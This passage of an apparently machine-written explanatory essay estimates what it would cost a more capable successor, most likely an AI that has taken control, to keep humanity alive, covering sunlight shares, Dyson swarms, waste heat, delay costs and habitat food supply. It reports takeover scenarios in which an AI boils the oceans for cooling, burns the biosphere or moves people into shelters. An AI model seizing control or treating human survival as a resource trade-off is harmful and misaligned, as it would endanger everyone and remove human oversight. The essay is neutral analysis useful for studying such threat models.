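# What it would cost a more capable successor to keep humanity alive, stored or emulated

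## What is being compared, and how cost is measured

If machines far more capable than people came to control the Earth and the Solar System, they might want to keep humanity in existence in some form. A "successor" here means any agent or civilisation, most likely an advanced AI, that decides what happens to humanity and to the resources around it. It helps to know how much of those resources each form would take, whichever side is right in a running dispute about what a successor would do. Some people expect it to sustain humanity because doing so would take such a small share of its resources, and others answer that the small share gives it no reason to do so.

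A successor has roughly five options:

- It could leave the Earth and its sunlight alone, so that living people carry on where they are, along with the rest of the biosphere.
- It could house living people in enclosed habitats that supply air, water and food. That keeps people without their planet.
- It could store human genomes, as data or inside frozen cells. That keeps the species' genes and no particular person.
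- It could store preserved brains or brain scans. A brain scan in this sense is a record of one brain detailed enough, its makers would hope, to rebuild that person's mind. Individual minds are then at rest.
- It could run emulations, which are computer models that reproduce the internal causal workings of particular brains. Individual minds are then running, assuming that an emulation has a mind at all.

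Stored genomes and stored brains are both archives from which humans might come back, but nobody is conscious in the meantime. Comparing prices across the list therefore takes some care, because the options provide different things. A freezer of cells costs far less than a city, but it does nothing for a person who wants to go on living.

### Units, and two kinds of cost

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, named the supplies of matter and energy as the factors that ultimately limit a technically advanced species. Most costs of keeping humans come down to these two. Matter is measured in kilograms, energy in joules, and power, the rate of using energy, in watts (joules per second). Storage, measured in bytes, needs matter to hold the data and some power to protect it. Computation, measured in arithmetic operations per second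 (FLOP/s), needs chips and a steady supply of power. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip of the mid-2020s, draws about 700 watts. Time is harder to convert into anything else, because a successor that loses a century can't recover it by building more power stations.

Some costs are one-off, such as those of scanning a brain, sequencing a genome or building a habitat. Others, such as food, electricity, cooling and repairs, continue for as long as the option does. If the one-off cost is *C* and the continuing cost is *r* per year, the total after *T* years is *C* + *rT*, so the ranking of two options can depend on how long the successor plans to keep them. A brain scan might be very expensive to make but cost almost nothing to store. An emulation needs the same scan, plus power for as long as it runs. Leaving the Earth alone requires almost no construction. Its cost is mostly the opportunity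 cost of whatever else the successor could have done with the same light, matter and time.

### Yardsticks

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day takes in about 8.4 million joules, or 97 watts averaged over the day. The usual round figure is 100 watts, so eight billion bodies need about 800 gigawatts (GW). The 100-watt and 800-GW figures both appear in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The ecology paper *The Macroecology of Sustainability* puts human metabolism higher, at about 120 watts.

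Metabolism gives only a minimum, because it leaves out the energy lost in growing food and everything people use besides food. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*, world energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025. That averages 19 terawatts (TW), or about 2,400 watts for each of eight billion people, 24 times what their bodies burn. In industrial societies the figure is over 10,000 watts per person, according to *The Macroecology of Sustainability*. Keeping eight billion people alive could therefore mean supplying anywhere from 0.8 TW to 80 TW, depending on how they live. The Energy Institute's review also includes an estimate that two-thirds of today's energy supply is wasted as heat, so a competent successor could provide the present standard of living with considerably less than 19 TW.

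The International Astronomical Union's standard values are 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's output and 1,361 watts per square metre for sunlight at the Earth's distance (IAU 2015). The Earth intercepts as much sunlight as a disc of the same radius, 6,378 kilometres, which has an area of 1.28 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Multiplying that area by the sunlight per square metre gives a total of 1.74 × 10¹⁷ watts reaching the Earth. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's *The Solar Constant* has nearly the same result, 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts.

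| Yardstick | Power | Fraction of the sunlight reaching the Earth | Fraction of the Sun's output | Source of the power figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human body | 100 W | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ | If Anyone Builds It |
| Eight billion bodies | 800 GW | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | If Anyone Builds It |
| World energy supply, 2025 | 19 TW | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | Energy Institute, converted from joules per year |
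| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.74 × 10¹⁷ W | 1 | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | calculated from IAU constants |
| The Sun's output | 3.83 × 10²⁶ W | 2.2 × 10⁹ | 1 | IAU |

The Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, which the Bureau of Meteorology correctly gives as 0.000000045 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* has the right fraction but gives the percentage as 0.0000045, which is a hundred times too high.

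### Absolute cost and share

An option's share is the fraction of all the resources a successor can ever use that the option takes up. The same absolute cost can be a large or small share, depending on those resources. For example, the 800 GW that eight billion human bodies burn is about 2 parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output of 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts, and about 5 parts in a million of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. For a successor that had only today's power stations and fuel, it would be about 4 percent of everything it had, which is a significant part of its budget.

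Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, expresses one such share in dollars. If the Sun's total output is scaled to the $170 billion fortune of the businessman Bernard Arnault, the sunlight that reaches Earth comes to $77.18. On the same scale, the food energy of eight billion people comes to about 0.04 cents.

The same calculation works for continuing energy use. The Sun will shine for roughly another five billion years. Over that time, eight billion human bodies would use about 1.3 × 10²⁹ joules, which the Sun emits in five and a half minutes.

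All such figures assume that the number of people stays roughly fixed. Dyson pointed out that growth of 1 percent a year multiplies a population and its industry by 10¹² in about 3,000 years. Starting from 800 GW, the same growth would use the Sun's entire output in about 3,400 years. On this reckoning, a successor could keep a promise to sustain humanity at its present size with very little of the Sun's output, but not a promise to let it grow without limit.

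Calling an option's use of resources negligible also requires specifying the resource, because an option can take a tiny share of one and a much larger share of another. The Earth intercepts 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Based on the IAU constants, its mass is about 0.3 percent of Jupiter's mass, which was Dyson's estimate of the matter that a civilisation might conceivably use in the Solar System. The Earth's share of that matter is about seven million times its share of the light.

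### The Dyson swarm

Comparisons with the Sun's output assume that the successor can collect it. The standard proposal is a Dyson swarm, a very large number of collectors orbiting a star to capture most of its light. Wright (2020), in *Dyson Spheres*, recounts that Dyson explained soon after his 1960 paper that he had meant a "loose collection or swarm of objects" on independent orbits. Dyson considered a solid shell, the version usually shown in popular culture, mechanically impossible. One reason Wright gives is that the star's gravity exerts no net force on a perfect shell around it, so nothing would keep the shell centred, and any small push would set it drifting towards the star.

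Dyson imagined a habitat made from Jupiter's matter, spread two to three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the Sun. Taking Jupiter apart would need as much energy as the Sun emits in 800 years. A swarm that only gathers power can be far thinner. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) propose building one from Mercury. Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to half a millimetre of iron, and they think mirrors could be much thinner than that. Overcoming Mercury's gravity to take it apart would need 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, or about 80 minutes of the Sun's output.

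Their plan is fast because each set of solar panels powers the production of more. It starts with one square kilometre of panels on Mercury. A third of the light that falls on them becomes useful power, and a tenth of that power goes into throwing material off the planet, which takes about nine million joules per kilogram. The first square kilometre would therefore lift some 30 kilograms a second. Half of the material is usable, and turning it into collectors takes five years. In that time the first panels power the production of nearly 700 square kilometres of new ones. About six such rounds would cover the whole sphere. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of the mass leaving in the last four.

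No swarm would deliver the Sun's full output as useful power, partly because the collectors would shade one another. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* (2023) models many small satellites on random orbits that avoid collisions but still let the satellites shade one another. They capture a fraction 1 − e^(−τ) of the starlight, where τ is their total area divided by the area of the sphere on which they orbit. The Mercury design has τ = 1, which would mean 63 percent; reaching 95 percent would take three times the area. Better-chosen orbits would reduce the overlap, and Armstrong and Sandberg do not regard it as a major difficulty. At their one-third efficiency, the usable power is between a fifth and a third of the Sun's output, depending on the overlap. So shares of a successor's usable power are three to five times the shares of raw sunlight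 in the table, which hardly matters next to fifteen powers of ten. A full swarm inside the Earth's orbit would also darken the Earth unless its builder left a gap.

Nobody has built any part of this, so all estimates for mature technology, whether of swarms, habitats or emulations, are extrapolations. Armstrong and Sandberg call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out which techniques are compatible with known physics and could plausibly come within reach. They assume that anything that happens in nature can eventually happen under human control, and that any task that can be done at all can be automated. They concede that it is much easier to show that a machine is physically possible than to estimate when, how or whether anyone could build it. The energy needed to take Mercury apart follows from gravity and will not change, but their estimate of 31 years for the job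 depends on factories that run and copy themselves without help, on a five-year cycle. If each cycle took fifty years, the job would take around three centuries.

### More than one star

A successor able to surround the Sun with collectors could presumably also spread to nearby stars, as Wright notes of any species with that ability. The Milky Way has about 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, and Armstrong and Sandberg argue that other galaxies are barely harder to reach, since a longer trip mainly means a longer wait. In their fusion-powered scenario, 15-tonne probes, each carrying a 30-gram self-copying machine, could reach about 760 million galaxies at 80 percent of the speed of light. Launching two probes at each of those galaxies would take six hours of a Dyson swarm's power. At 99 percent of the speed of light, probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies.

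The accelerating expansion of the universe sets an outer limit on what can be reached, because it carries distant galaxies away too fast for anything to catch them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls the part that people can still influence the "affectable universe" and treats its edge as a physical bound on what a spacefaring civilisation could ever achieve. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that signals sent from Earth will pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars in all.

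For a successor that expands, power use should be compared with the total output of these stars. The 800 GW for eight billion bodies is about 8 × 10⁻²⁷ of the light of the Milky Way and 10⁻³⁶ of the light of every star in reach. Both figures assume that every star is as bright as the Sun. Most are dimmer, but the fractions would still be tiny if they were a hundred times larger. Galaxies also keep moving out of reach while a successor waits, so anything that postpones its departure has a delay cost, measured in lost galaxies, which abundant power would not reduce.

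## Leaving the Earth and its sunlight in place

A successor that left the Earth alone and put its industry elsewhere would give up a little of the Sun's light, the Earth's matter, the ocean's cooling water, and some time. Figures below without a source are new calculations from standard physical constants and round estimates, and most are accurate to only one or two significant digits.

### The share of sunlight

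The Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. It blocks a disc of area π*R*², where *R* is its radius, out of a sphere of area 4π*d*², where *d* is its distance from the Sun, 149.6 million kilometres. The fraction is therefore *R*² / 4*d*². Since *R*/*d* is 4.26 × 10⁻⁵, this comes to 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰. Yudkowsky uses the same figure for the share of sunlight that a shell of collectors would lose by leaving a hole for the Earth.

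This figure is a lower limit. The loss would be that small only if the swarm caught all the sunlight not bound for the Earth, which is hard to arrange with collectors on real orbits.

### Holes and rings in a swarm

Armstrong and Sandberg's plan puts a swarm of collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun, 58 million kilometres. Collectors there orbit the Sun in 88 days, while the Earth takes a year. A gap that orbited with the collectors would therefore line up with the Earth for only a few hours every 116 days, and the Earth would be dark the rest of the time. If Anyone Builds It raises this problem in a note and concludes that a gap that follows the Earth is physically possible but would take effort.

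One simple way to preserve the Earth's sunlight is to keep collectors out of every position that could ever come between the Earth and the Sun. Those positions form a ring around the Sun in the plane of the Earth's orbit. If the Sun were a point of light, the ring would be about 0.005 degrees wide, the width of the Earth as seen from the Sun, and would take up a fraction *R*/*d* of the sphere, or 4.3 parts in 100,000. That is already 94,000 times the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth.

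The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres across, and the Earth receives light from its whole disc. To let all of that light through, the opening at Mercury's distance needs a radius of about 429,000 kilometres, compared with 2,500 kilometres if the Sun were a point. This widens the ring to 0.74 percent of the sphere's area.

Another problem is that no ordinary orbit stays out of the ring. Any freely orbiting body moves in a plane through the Sun's centre, so its orbit either lies in the plane of the Earth's orbit or crosses that plane twice per circuit. To gather light in every direction, a swarm needs belts of collectors at many different angles, and all of them would pass through the ring. Centauri Dreams' *Megastructures* (2025) adds that only a limited number of belts fit without crossing one another. Collectors could avoid the ring only by hovering on the pressure of sunlight, which requires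 a sail of at most 1.5 grams per square metre. Armstrong and Sandberg's collectors are over two thousand times heavier.

A more practical design would drop the ring and have each collector fold up, or turn its edge to the Sun, whenever it was about to shade the Earth. A collector orbiting in the Earth's plane would do this for about six and a half hours every 116 days and lose 0.24 percent of its output. Averaged over the whole swarm, the loss would be 1.4 parts in 100,000.

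| Opening in a swarm at Mercury's distance | Fraction of sunlight let through | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Only the light that strikes the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W |
| Hole that follows the Earth | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10²¹ W |
| Ring, if the Sun were a point | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6 × 10²² W |
| Ring, with the real Sun | 7.4 × 10⁻³ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ W |

Nearly all the light that passes through any of these openings misses the Earth, and a second set of collectors further out can catch it. Because sunlight is weaker there, a collector just beyond the Earth's orbit needs about eight times the area it would need at Mercury's distance for the same power. Catching everything that comes through the 0.74 percent ring would add about 6 percent to the swarm's total area. The successor would then lose little more than the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that reaches the Earth. It would still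 have to build the extra collectors, and to steer the inner ones for as long as it kept the promise, because collectors that broke down and drifted would gradually shade the Earth.

### Waste heat

A swarm also gives off heat. At Armstrong and Sandberg's efficiency, a third of the captured light becomes useful power and the collectors radiate the rest as infrared. From the Earth, the swarm would look like a glowing disc 46 degrees across, compared with half a degree for the Sun. If it radiated evenly in all directions, the Earth would receive two-thirds as much energy in infrared as it normally gets from sunlight, on top of the sunlight that came through the gap.

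A planet's equilibrium temperature rises with the fourth root of the power it absorbs, so the extra infrared would warm the Earth by 35 to 46°C, depending on how much of it the planet reflected. This excludes any further warming from water vapour. *If Anyone Builds It* states that the infrared would cook the Earth unless the successor aimed it carefully, and this estimate supports that claim.

Aiming the waste heat away from the Earth should take little energy. From a typical collector the Earth covers about a billionth of the sky, so a radiator that avoids that direction loses almost none of its cooling. The main requirement is extra equipment, because every radiator in line of sight of the Earth needs a shield that keeps tracking it. The useful third of the power also eventually becomes heat wherever the successor uses it, so the same precautions apply there.

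A swarm built outside the Earth's orbit would not need a gap, because it would not stand between the Earth and the Sun. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that only a sphere of solar cells that extends beyond the Earth's orbit could let life on Earth continue while keeping the cells at a suitable temperature. But the Earth would then be inside a warm shell. Thompson, in *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, reports Peters's figure of 140°C for the warming from a large sphere. Peters suggests a partial sphere at 2.13 times the Earth's distance from the Sun, which would contain 1.3 × 10²³ kilograms of silicon, generate 4 percent of the Sun's power and warm the Earth by less than 3°C.

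If the alternative were a complete swarm, forgoing the other 96 percent would mean giving up two billion times the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Not all of that loss should be attributed to sparing the Earth, though, because Peters chose the design with the Solar System's supply of materials in mind. A successor limited to silicon cells might not capture much more than 4 percent even if it had no interest in the Earth.

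### Lighting the Earth artificially

A successor could instead close the swarm completely and send light back to the Earth. If its collectors were one-third efficient and its lamps one-half efficient, each joule of lamplight would take six joules of sunlight. Replacing all of the Earth's sunlight would then take about 10¹⁸ watts, or 2.7 parts in a billion of the Sun's output. This is six times the Earth's natural share, but only about one five-thousandth of the light that a moving hole lets through with no outer collectors behind it. Mirrors would need less sunlight than lamps because they skip both conversions, and the swarm would consist mostly of mirrors anyway.

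The Earth may not need all of its sunlight. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* separates the sunlight that farms, solar panels and wild plants use from the light that only heats the ground or reflects back into space. Plants grow on roughly the visible part of the spectrum, which carries a little under half of the energy. Lamps that supplied only this part would need about 1.2 parts in a billion of the Sun's output, and stray infrared from the swarm could provide warmth. But the atmosphere would absorb much of the infrared high up, so the ground could be cold and the weather strange even if the Earth received the right total energy. Copying ordinary sunlight is the safer way to keep the present biosphere, and it takes only about twice as much power.

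If the successor wanted the Sun's matter, it could keep the Earth lit only with artificial light. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions proposals to lift matter out of the Sun and fuse it in power plants, which would waste less of the energy. Leaving the Sun burning would then mean giving up the whole star, rather than just the 4.5 parts in 10¹⁰ of its light that reach the Earth. Lighting the Earth artificially would take little of that matter. Fusing hydrogen into helium releases about 0.7 percent of its mass as energy, so 280 kilograms of hydrogen a second would match the sunlight that the Earth receives now. Over five billion years that adds up to 4 × 10¹⁹ kilograms, less than a thousandth of the Moon's mass. Lamps that wasted half the power would double the hydrogen needed.

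### The planet as raw material

The Earth is a much larger item when measured in matter, because it contains about half the rock and metal in the four inner planets and the Moon. For a successor that never left the Solar System and needed iron and silicon more than hydrogen, leaving the Earth in place would mean giving up a good part of the most convenient supply.

The successor probably would not need the Earth's half of the rocky planets' mass. Armstrong and Sandberg's complete swarm needs only half of Mercury, which has one-eighteenth of the Earth's mass. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls even that assumption conservative, because better materials could make it unnecessary to dismantle any planets. Peters's design uses more silicon than Mercury is likely to have, but Venus, which probably has a composition like the Earth's, should have several times the required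 amount. Removing material from the Earth would also take more energy. Lifting a kilogram off it takes 63 million joules, seven times as much as on Mercury, and dismantling the whole planet would take about a week of the Sun's entire output. If the successor could extract matter from the Sun, it would have access to more than 4,000 Earth masses of elements heavier than helium.

The oceans would be useful to a successor mainly for absorbing heat. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that an AI will start on Earth, where it could boil off the oceans to cool its computers. Heating all that water to boiling point and evaporating it would absorb about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, which is 660 years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth but less than ten seconds of the Sun's output. A successor could use the oceans this way only once, and the heat would stay on the planet in the steam until it radiated into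 space.

A more lasting restriction is that a living Earth has to stay cool. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) models planets whose inhabitants' energy use keeps growing exponentially, and tracks the damage as their surfaces warm, up to the eventual loss of liquid water. Waste heat equal to 1 percent of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, would warm the planet by around 0.6°C. A successor that limited warming to this level could still use about 60 times the world's present energy supply on the ground. Without such a limit, it could let the surface reach 330°C, and the planet would then radiate roughly 4 × 10¹⁸ watts. Sparing the Earth would therefore cut the power a successor could use there by a factor of about 3,000. How much that matters depends on how soon its industry moves into space.

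Nate Soares has argued that the biosphere would be worth burning too, because extra energy early on would speed up everything after it. He recalled, from a calculation he warned was years old, that a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area. Ecologists usually estimate that all living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which corresponds to 1.1 trillion tonnes of dry matter. At 18 million joules per kilogram, burning it would release 2 × 10²² joules.

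Nearly all of it is on land, and spread over that area it comes to 130 million joules per square metre. An average day's sunlight at ground level delivers about 16 million, so the ratio is about eight. Soares's figure is about right for average land, but too low for a tropical forest, where the ratio may be around thirty, and too high for the whole planet, including oceans, where it is between two and three.

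The biosphere holds little energy compared with sunlight. The Earth intercepts as much in 32 hours, and the Sun emits as much in 50 microseconds. The biosphere would matter more to a successor that had only today's power stations, because it holds about 33 years of the world's energy supply. But the proven reserves of coal, oil and gas hold about twice as much, and a successor could use those first.

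### What a year of delay costs

All of these restrictions could slow a successor's expansion. If it intends to spread between galaxies, the delay would also put more of them out of reach. Ord puts the edge of the affectable universe at 16.5 billion light years. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it.

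The boundary of the reachable region closes in by about one light year each year, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion of the universe. Volume scales with the cube of the radius, so the region loses about 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year, which Ord rounds to one part in 5 billion. The region has about 20 billion galaxies, and on average about three go out of reach each year. Galaxies in groups and clusters cross the boundary together, so the losses are uneven from year to year.

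According to Ord, slower travel shrinks the reachable region but hardly changes the fraction lost each year, at any speed of at least 2 percent of the speed of light. For Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion-powered probes, which could reach about 760 million galaxies, the loss is one galaxy every six or seven years. These figures depend on the standard cosmological model. Ord acknowledges that the expansion of space might not keep accelerating, in which case the limit would have to be recalculated and this loss could disappear.

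*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) measures delay in colonizing space by the number of potential lives lost. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters that includes the Milky Way, has 10¹³ stars, and that each star's resources could support 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. Each century of delay then loses about 10³⁸ lives, or 10²⁹ every second. If only biological humans are counted, at ten billion per star, the loss is still over 10¹³ lives per second.

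Most of this loss comes from stars that burn while nobody uses their light. A star like the Sun has about five billion years left, so each year of delay wastes one part in five billion of its remaining output. Galaxies happen to move out of reach at the same rate, so counting both would perhaps double the loss from delay, which would still be a tiny share of the total. Bostrom concludes that cutting the risk of never colonising space by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years, which implies a loss of less than one part in a billion per year.

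### How long sparing the Earth would take

The cost also depends on how long the delay lasts, and the evidence on that is thin. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping physical humans alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. Greenblatt expects this slowdown to be the largest part of the cost, probably well under a billionth of all the resources the AIs will ever have. Preserving the Earth itself would cost more than keeping its people in shelters, but Greenblatt guesses that it would still take less than a billionth of those resources.

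Multiplying the delay by Ord's rate gives the same range. A month's delay loses 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the reachable universe, or a quarter of a galaxy on average, and a year's delay loses 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, or three galaxies.

Greenblatt offers no model for the month or the year, but Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, in which the solar panels double about every six months on average, allows a rough check. If sparing the Earth meant starting with a tenth less equipment, the schedule would slip by about a month. Starting with only a quarter of the equipment would delay it by about a year. Even the 3,000-fold cut in power on a cool Earth would delay it by only six years, assuming the successor would otherwise have sent a proportionally bigger first shipment to Mercury. The shipment can be small, since one square kilometre of panels there would weigh at most 4,000 tonnes and yield 3 gigawatts, about as much as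 three large nuclear reactors.

We can also put a ceiling on the delay. Suppose a successor left the entire Solar System alone, apart from what it needed for one launch, and built its first swarm at Alpha Centauri, which is 4.4 light years away and has two stars fairly similar to the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg describe a 35-tonne fission-powered probe that travels at half the speed of light. Its kinetic energy would be about 5 × 10²⁰ joules, or ten months of the world's present energy supply, and the trip would take just under nine years. If there was enough rock at Alpha Centauri, the successor would have lost a little under two parts in a billion of the reachable universe. Anyone who estimates a longer delay has to explain why the successor couldn't do this.

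Delay is therefore by far the largest loss for a successor that expands and can wait. Ord estimates the total starlight of the affectable universe at 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and the Earth's sunlight is 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of that total. A successor that gives up this sunlight forever loses as much as if it had started expanding a trillionth of a second late. If it also gives up the light through the widest ring in the table, with nothing outside the ring to catch it, the equivalent delay rises to about eleven microseconds.

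A delay might also gain more than it loses. Ord notes that a year's wait would be worthwhile if it raised the speed of the spacecraft, or the chance of surviving to launch them, by one part in five billion. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so going from 80 to 81 percent of the speed of light adds almost 4 percent, enough to make up for nearly 200 million years of waiting. *To reduce astronomical waste* concludes from such reasoning that a civilisation should take its time and then go very fast. One reply there is that settling the nearest galaxies early would provide far more resources for research. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) likewise finds that it is effective to expand slowly nearby first and gather resources for faster travel later. Neither point makes the first month very valuable to a successor without rivals.

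### Successors that stay at home or can't wait

The ranking of burdens changes for a successor that never leaves the solar system. Other galaxies are irrelevant to it, so a month's delay loses it only one month out of five billion years of sunlight. Giving up the Earth's share of the light loses it 27 times as much sunlight as the delay, and the gap, the shields and the Earth's matter become the main items.

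A successor might also discount the future, valuing resources less the later they arrive. At a discount rate of ρ per year, a delay of *t* years reduces the value of everything it hopes to gain by a fraction 1 − e^(−ρ*t*). At 3 percent, an ordinary rate in human finance, a one-month delay reduces that value by a quarter of one percent.

| Successor | Earth's sunlight, given up for good | One month's delay | One year's delay |
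|---|---|---|---|
| Expands, doesn't discount | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Stays at the Sun, doesn't discount | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Stays at the Sun, discounts at 3 percent a year | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ | 3 × 10⁻² |

A discount rate that people would consider normal multiplies the loss from a month's delay by about 150 million. Greenblatt makes an exception for AIs that are "impatient" enough to lose much more than one part in a million of the value from a month's delay. That threshold corresponds to a discount rate of only about 0.001 percent a year, at which the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, is already worth practically nothing. An impatient successor would care mostly about what it could use in its first years or decades, and the oceans and the biosphere are available from the first day. Greenblatt thinks that most kinds of impatience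 also make an AI less interested in taking over, since much of the value would be gone by the time it finished, and more willing to accept a deal with humans.

Competition could have the same effect on a successor that was otherwise patient. Sandberg finds that when two groups of the same species race for the universe and can see what each other is doing, the one with more resources shuts the other out completely. In such a race, a successor that spent a month sparing the Earth could lose everything it might have reached, if the delay put its rival ahead. Greenblatt's estimate excludes the case in which several AIs compete in an industrial race, fail to coordinate, and would each lose a substantial part of their resources by keeping humans alive.

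## Keeping people alive in enclosed habitats

A successor that wanted the Earth's matter, or its oceans as coolant, could still keep people alive by moving them into sealed shelters or space habitats. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* mentions an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere while people live on in a shelter. Machines in these habitats would have to grow all the food and clean all the air and water, which sunlight and the biosphere now do without the successor's help.

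*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* allows 800 GW for everyone's bodies. This is a minimum, because it leaves out the energy needed to make the food. As before, figures without a source are new calculations.

### Crops under lamps

An indoor farm turns electricity into light, and its plants turn some of the light into food. *Vertical farming limitations and potential demonstrated by back-of-the-envelope calculations* (Lovat, Noor and Milo, 2025) estimates how much of the electricity ends up as food energy. One commercial farm in its survey used five million kilowatt-hours a year to grow 500,000 kilograms of lettuce, or 10 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. A kilogram of lettuce contains about 0.1 kilowatt-hours of food energy, so the farm was about 1 percent efficient. Efficiency ranged from 0.4 to 1.9 percent across the 19 studies compiled in the paper, which takes 1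 to 2 percent as current best practice.

At that efficiency, growing food for a person who eats 100 watts' worth takes 5 to 10 kilowatts (kW) of electricity. Eight billion people would need 40 to 80 terawatts (TW), two to four times the world's present energy supply. Staple crops could need even more electricity, since most working vertical farms grow leafy vegetables such as lettuce, which is nearly all edible, while only about half of a wheat plant is.

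Space research gives a similar answer. *NASA's Contributions to Vertical Farming* (Wheeler, 2020) concludes from Russian and American experiments that about 50 square metres of crops can supply one person's 2,500 kilocalories a day. The crops need about 40 moles of photons per square metre per day. A mole of the red and blue photons suited to plants carries roughly 0.2 million joules, so the plot needs 4.6 kW of light. The best LEDs turn 70 to 80 percent of their electricity into light, so they would draw about 6 kW. The food contains about 2 percent of that energy, before counting the electricity used for pumping and cooling.

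Most of the loss happens inside the plant, where at least two-thirds of the energy is lost between the first step of photosynthesis and the finished carbohydrate. Lovat and colleagues estimate that present-day plants can store at most about 10 percent of the light energy, under ideal conditions. Some potatoes have come fairly close. Wheeler reports tests at the University of Wisconsin that yielded 0.82 grams of edible dry matter per mole of photons, or nearly 7 percent. With good LEDs, someone who could live on those potatoes would need about 2 kW of lighting.

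A habitat in space could also use mirrors to shine sunlight directly on the crops. This would take only about a third less sunlight than using solar panels and lamps, because plants can use at most half of the spectrum.

### Food from microbes

Bacteria can grow without light. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) models a process in which electricity splits water into hydrogen and oxygen, and bacteria use the hydrogen as fuel to build their cells from carbon dioxide. The hydrogen holds about 70 percent of the energy used to split the water, and the bacteria store 32 percent of the hydrogen's energy. Supporting processes, such as capturing carbon dioxide, making nutrients, and stirring and cooling the tanks, take 17 to 36 percent of all the electricity. Overall, then, 14 to 19 percent of the electrical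 energy ends up in the bacteria, so supplying 100 watts in the form of dried bacteria would take 540 to 700 watts of electricity.

Humans can't eat whole bacteria in large amounts. The cells are rich in nucleic acids, which the body breaks down into uric acid, and too much uric acid causes gout. For human food, Leger and colleagues therefore assume a filter that keeps only the protein. The protein contains 46 to 63 percent of the energy, so the power requirement rises to roughly 1 to 1.3 kW per person.

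That is still four to ten times less than crops under lamps. But a full diet would also need fats and carbohydrates, which would have to come from another source or perhaps be retained by a filter that removed only the nucleic acids. The growth efficiencies come from laboratories rather than factories, and the calculation leaves out the energy needed to build the equipment.

Leger and colleagues find that microbes grown with solar power would produce more calories and protein per area than staple crops at every relevant level of sunlight. Their average yields imply that a person eating 2,000 kilocalories a day needs about 280 square metres of maize field. Wheeler's indoor plot is much smaller because it is brightly lit and harvested all year.

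### Air, water and heat

Growing food also recycles the air. The body combines food with oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide and water, and plants reverse the reaction. A habitat that grows all its food and breaks down all its waste should produce about as much oxygen as it uses. According to Wheeler, 20 to 25 square metres of crops supply enough oxygen for one person, so a plot large enough to feed someone makes about twice the oxygen they breathe. Composting or burning the inedible parts of the plants uses up the surplus.

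Machines can do the same job. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* (O'Sullivan, Kohl and colleagues, 2026) cites a target of 1,000 watts for the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the International Space Station's air for a crew of four. Each person uses about 0.84 kilograms of oxygen a day, and splitting enough water to supply it takes 250 watts per person at 70 percent efficiency. A habitat that made its food from hydrogen would get this oxygen as a by-product.

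*Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* (Ellery, 2021) lists about 3 kilograms of water per person each day for drinking and food, and 26 for washing, laundry, dishes and toilets. Purifying all of it by boiling, without recovering the heat, would take nearly 900 watts, but a still that reuses its heat needs only a fraction of that. Crops purify water too. Wheat gives off about 5 litres of clean vapour per square metre each day, so one person's plot could supply 250 litres a day.

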